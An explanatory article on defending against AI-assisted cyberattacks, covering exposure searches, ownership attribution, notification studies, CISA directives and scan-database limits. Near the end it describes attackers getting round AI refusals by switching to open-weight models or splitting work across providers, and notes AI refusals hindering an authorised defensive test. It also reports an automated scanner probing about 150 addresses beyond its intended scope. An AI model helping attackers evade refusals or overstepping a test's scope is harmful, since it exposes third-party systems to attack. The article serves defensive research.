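On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

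All of those changes can increase the number of attacks without changing how attackers choose their targets. An operator with a list of 1,000 hosts might once have tried 50 a month and can now try 500 with an agent's help. Attacks rise tenfold, but the list is the same one a person or script drew up earlier. More persistent attackers also return to the same victims more often, and cheaper tools attract new attackers, who may choose their victims in conventional ways.

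A change in the kinds of victims would be better evidence, for example if a growing share of attacks hit rare products or very small organisations. But agents might just be working further down lists that people had made, reaching hosts that nobody used to have time for. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need prompts or session logs from a representative sample of the attacks, including failed ones.

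## How defenders can use the same data

Defenders can search the same scan databases for their own systems and fix the weak ones before an attacker reaches them. They can do this without knowing whether a person or an AI agent might choose those systems as targets. An attacker can skip a host that is hard to identify, but a defender has to work out who runs it and get that person to act, which usually takes much longer than the search.

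### Finding exposed systems and ranking them

An organisation can search a scan database for its registered addresses, its domain names and the names in its certificates, then compare the results with its inventory. *Experts found hundreds of devices within federal networks having internet-exposed management interfaces* (Paganini, 2023) describes such a search covering more than 50 US federal bodies. Censys staff identified over 13,000 hosts and looked more closely at about 1,300. They found hundreds of devices whose management interface, the page or service administrators use to configure a device, was open to the internet.

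Outsiders can survey a whole industry in a similar way. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, Vallet and Monnier (2026) combined Shodan records with other public sources to examine 129 organisations in March 2026. They checked each result by hand and kept 475 findings. Almost half of the organisations (46%) had at least one finding rated high or critical, such as a database open to the internet. Only 24% of the findings were exposed ports or known flaws. The largest group, 37%, concerned weak protection against forged email, which a search for exposed services would have missed.

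Owners can rank their exposed systems better than an attacker can, because they can log in and check them. The owner of an n8n server, for example, can quickly see whether it has a public form of the kind the published attack needs. A language model helps most when nobody on the staff recognises a product. It can identify the device, find the manufacturer's security notice and explain which settings the flaw depends on. Methods such as ValQID, which did well on rare manufacturers, should be as useful to defenders as to attackers, but the tests did not measure whether using them led anyone to fix a weakness sooner.

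### Working out who is responsible

An internet company may hold a large block of addresses and lease part of it to a hosting provider, which leases a single address to a customer. *TagZilla* (2026), a paper on labelling malicious addresses, defines the owner as the party at the end of this chain who controls how the address is used. Public registration data often lists a company further up the chain, especially for industrial equipment.

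Asking a language model who owns a system is risky if the model has to answer from memory, because a wrong answer could lead a defender to send details of a weakness to a stranger. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) tested models on domains connected with popular brands. When the models listed a brand's domains from memory, up to 82% of the answers were correct. When they had to decide whether a given domain belonged to the brand, without outside tools, their macro F1 was at most 37%. Models would probably do worse on a small clinic, because their training data contains much less text about it.

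Models do much better with an organisation's own records. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first studies how a company records responsibility. For example, a server's label might lead to a code repository whose contributors may look after the server. Ordinary software tests each rule on the company's data before agents rely on it. The agents then search tickets, code history and activity logs for each resource. If an automated process created the resource, they look for the person behind that process.

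| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gilat and colleagues' system | 92.1% | 86.6% |
| General-purpose agent | 54.8% | 77.4% |

Both scores give more weight to people closely connected with a resource. The test covered 100 cloud resources in one organisation. The researchers, who work for the security company that built the system, had no complete list of owners, so they measured recall only against owners that at least one of the two systems found. True recall could be lower.

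With this approach, an education authority could use its tickets and staff records to find out who maintains a forgotten heating controller, but a national cybersecurity agency usually couldn't because it doesn't have those records.

### What controlled studies of notification found

Once defenders outside an organisation have found a contact, they can send a warning. Some owners would have fixed the problem anyway, so to judge whether warnings work, researchers need to compare owners who were warned with similar owners who were not.

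*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) describes a randomised experiment with 1,359 operators of German websites that exposed files such as server settings or database backups. Some operators received a letter, some an email and some nothing.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied 1,688 customers of a European internet provider whose devices attackers could use to flood other systems with traffic. The provider quarantined some customers, limiting their web browsers to a page about the problem and a few permitted sites. It emailed others and left the rest alone when it ran out of capacity, which made the groups close to random.

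In an earlier campaign, researchers warned network operators about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. They divided the operators at random and warned one half nine days before the other. Vallet and Monnier, whose comparison was not randomised, sent reports about 43 of the domains they had examined, then repeated their survey eight months later.

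| Study | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after eight days | 39.5% of operators had begun | 26.8% had begun |
| Çetin and colleagues | 87% if quarantined, 76% if emailed | Over half |
| Maass and colleagues, after a month | 48.9% | 4.3% |
| Vallet and Monnier, after eight months | 52% of serious findings | 54% of serious findings |

The German warnings worked unusually well, partly because the researchers had collected every address by hand from the contact details that German law requires website operators to publish. The problems were also easy to fix, often by removing a single file. Of the recipients who were sent letters, 59% fixed everything, compared with 40% of those sent emails. Sending 500 letters cost about €400, so each additional site fixed by using letters instead of emails cost about €4, not counting the time spent finding addresses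 and filling envelopes.

Many of the internet provider's customers seemed to fix the problem without a warning because their devices were visible only briefly. A device its owner had switched off for good would count as fixed. Without the comparison group, the 76% for email would have made email look far more effective than it was.

The French result is the least certain. It is based on 44 findings with a report and 35 without, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 24 percentage points worse to 20 points better. The real uncertainty is larger, because several findings could belong to the same organisation and some organisations in the group without a report may have received one. A warning might also have led owners to act sooner, which a single check after eight months could not detect.

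Warnings sent through national cybersecurity response teams may work better than direct messages. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes warning campaigns about a weakness in the domain name system (DNS), including one that contacted 168 national teams. After three campaigns, owners had fixed 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable name servers. These figures include owners who would have acted anyway, so they don't measure the warnings' effect.

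### Why small owners often don't respond

Some warnings never reach the owner because they go to a hosting or internet provider that doesn't pass them on. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting providers and web agencies. Most handled such warnings routinely, but many thought customers were responsible for weaknesses in their own websites. The providers charged low fees and dealt with many break-ins every day, so spending an hour on one customer's outdated software made little business sense. They also complained that owners were negligent. Earlier research found that owners often underestimate the value of their sites or lack the skill to secure them.

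Stivala and colleagues estimate that, on average, 20% to 30% of website problems are fixed after a warning. Fix rates can be lower for other systems. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews a 2016 campaign that included industrial control systems and led to fixes for at most 18% of the hosts.

Owners who do receive a warning may suspect fraud. In the German experiment, nine recipients phoned the university, often to check that the message was real, even though the message contained no phone number. Adding a description of a possible attack made almost no difference to the success of emails and reduced that of letters from 64% to 52%. This suggests that more persuasive wording, such as a description that a language model could tailor to each owner, won't necessarily help.

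Some owners patch without replying to a warning. More than three quarters of the operators in the Heartbleed campaign never replied, yet 59% of these had begun patching within three weeks. Other owners understand the warning but choose not to act. Çetin and colleagues found that 16% of notified customers were unwilling to fix the problem because they didn't want to change how they used their device.

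Cloud providers could reach many owners who won't act on their own. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find copies of Ollama, a program for running language models. For five known flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with an affected version upgraded to a fixed one. The overall mix of versions improved mainly because new installations replaced old ones that disappeared. The five networks with the most exposed copies all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Xu and colleagues recommend that these companies warn their customers and that Ollama have safer default settings. Safer defaults would protect new owners even if they never read a security notice, but would do little for existing installations.

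### Public scanning and government directives

Shadowserver sends free reports to network owners who sign up, listing addresses in their networks where its scans found a problem. The internet provider that Çetin and colleagues studied received these reports daily and matched the addresses to its customers. This solves much of the problem of identifying who is responsible for an address, because the provider knows who was using it on a given day. The provider still had to decide whom to contact. Its quarantine system had room for only 100 customers, and it gave priority to those with malware. About 11% of notified customers complained about the disruption from quarantine, and few providers could safely cut off a hospital.

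Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) scans systems hosted in the UK for known flaws and runs a free warning service for organisations that register. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also offers free scans, and it can order federal civilian agencies to fix what it finds.

In June 2023, CISA ordered those agencies to deal with exposed management interfaces within 14 days of discovery. According to CISA's guidance for the directive, *BOD 23-02*, the order covers devices such as routers, firewalls and remote-access systems. To comply, an agency can take the interface off the public internet or put it behind a separate system that checks every user. CISA tells agencies about the exposed interfaces it finds but doesn't notify them when it finds none, and it expects them to search for themselves as well.

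The Censys search that found hundreds of exposed federal interfaces was reported in the news exactly two weeks after the directive. Its count is therefore a useful starting point but provides little evidence of whether the directive worked.

CISA has also ordered agencies to remove equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. In 2025, after finding that two flaws in Cisco firewalls posed an unacceptable risk, CISA told agencies to disconnect the unsupported models and upgrade the ones they kept. A broader directive in February 2026 covered unsupported edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies had three months to list these devices and a year to replace those whose support had already ended. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable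 Edge Devices* reports that further deadlines extend over 24 months.

These orders bind only federal civilian agencies. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) urges everyone else to follow the same advice, but nobody enforces a deadline for a small clinic, which may have no budget for a new firewall.

### Which fixes take a host off the list

Some fixes remove a host from the list an attacker gets from a scan database. Others leave it there but make the attack fail.

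| Fix | What a later scan finds | What happens if an attacker tries |
|---|---|---|
| Move the management page to a private network | No public page | The attacker can't reach the page |
| Require multi-factor login | The same page as before | A stolen or guessed password isn't enough |
| Install a patch | The same product, perhaps with a new version number | The known flaw no longer works |
| Retire an unsupported device | Nothing, unless its replacement is exposed | The attacker can't reach the old device |

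Removing a page from the internet also protects it against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Even an agent that is good at identifying rare products needs to reach the page first. This makes removal especially valuable for small owners, who may not have anyone to install patches every month. It won't work for systems that have to accept connections from outside, such as public websites and remote-access gateways.

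Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, or closing the management pages to the public would have stopped the password guessing in the FortiGate campaign. AWS recommended both. But a flaw in the device can let an attacker bypass its login, so CISA wants the system that checks users to be separate from the device it protects.

A patched host may stay on an attacker's list, particularly if the manufacturer fixed the flaw without changing the version number. The owner may therefore see as many attempts as before, though they now fail. When the next flaw appears, the host is already on the list, and the owner has to patch again. An unsupported device gets no more patches, so its owner can only remove or isolate it.

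Some databases still list a host for a time after it is taken offline, so an attacker may keep trying its address long afterward.

### Checking that the fix worked

A second search of the scan database isn't enough to confirm a fix. Vallet and Monnier point out that a port may be missing from Shodan's later results because its record expired, not because the port was closed. The host may also have moved. Half of the Ollama addresses in Xu and colleagues' study appeared on five days or fewer, so an address that stops responding is weak evidence that the owner secured the host.

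Owners can connect to their own system from outside their network and test whether the weakness is still there. Outsiders have to be more careful, and automated tools make it easy to overstep. Vallet and Monnier intended to use only existing records and ordinary web requests, but during their second survey their scanner also opened direct connections to database and remote-access ports on about 150 addresses. They removed that function and left the results out of their figures. A defender who lets an agent check fixes should limit it to listed addresses and harmless tests, and enforce those limits outside the model.

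### Limiting scan database accounts

Companies that run scan databases can check who their customers are, limit the number of results and withhold sensitive records, as Censys does with some data on industrial equipment. An attacker can then use a company with looser rules or scan the internet directly. Xu and colleagues checked one port across the whole IPv4 internet every day, and the FortiGate operator scanned for management pages instead of relying on a database.

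Limits can still make an attacker's work harder and more visible. Unlike a database search, a direct scan contacts every host, including honeypots, and gives network owners an address to block. Scanning one port is easy, but scanning all of them takes much longer. Limits should therefore most affect attackers looking for rare products on unusual ports, who would have to scan many more ports without the database.

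Access checks mainly burden researchers and small defenders, who may struggle to prove that they deserve access. A company could reduce this burden by giving account holders full results for addresses they can show they control, and more limited results for all other addresses. The education authority could then find all its heating controllers without receiving a list of other people's. Researchers who study the whole internet would still need wider access, and would have to pass more thorough checks to get it.

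### Refusals and bans by AI companies

AI companies can refuse harmful requests and close accounts, but attackers can switch to another company or to an open-weight model. OpenAI's models refused some requests from the operator whose agent chose n8n, but that agent ran on DeepSeek's model. Refusals are also hard to apply when each request looks harmless. A script that sorts a list of hosts is the same whether the hosts belong to the person asking or to strangers. An attacker can also divide the work between companies so that none sees all of it.

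Switching has drawbacks for attackers, though. BOSSAI's operator, for example, had to fall back on weaker local models. Even if an attacker eventually gets around a refusal, the delay can reduce the number of hosts they have time to try. This benefit will shrink if open-weight models become as capable and as cheap to run.

Another reason for these controls is that commercial services keep records. A company that recognises a campaign in its records can warn the targets, but it can't do this if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

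Refusals by AI models can also hinder defenders, as they did with two of the agent systems in Lin and colleagues' authorised test. An AI company could avoid some of these refusals by verifying who security staff are and which addresses they may test. The operator of a scan database could make similar checks.
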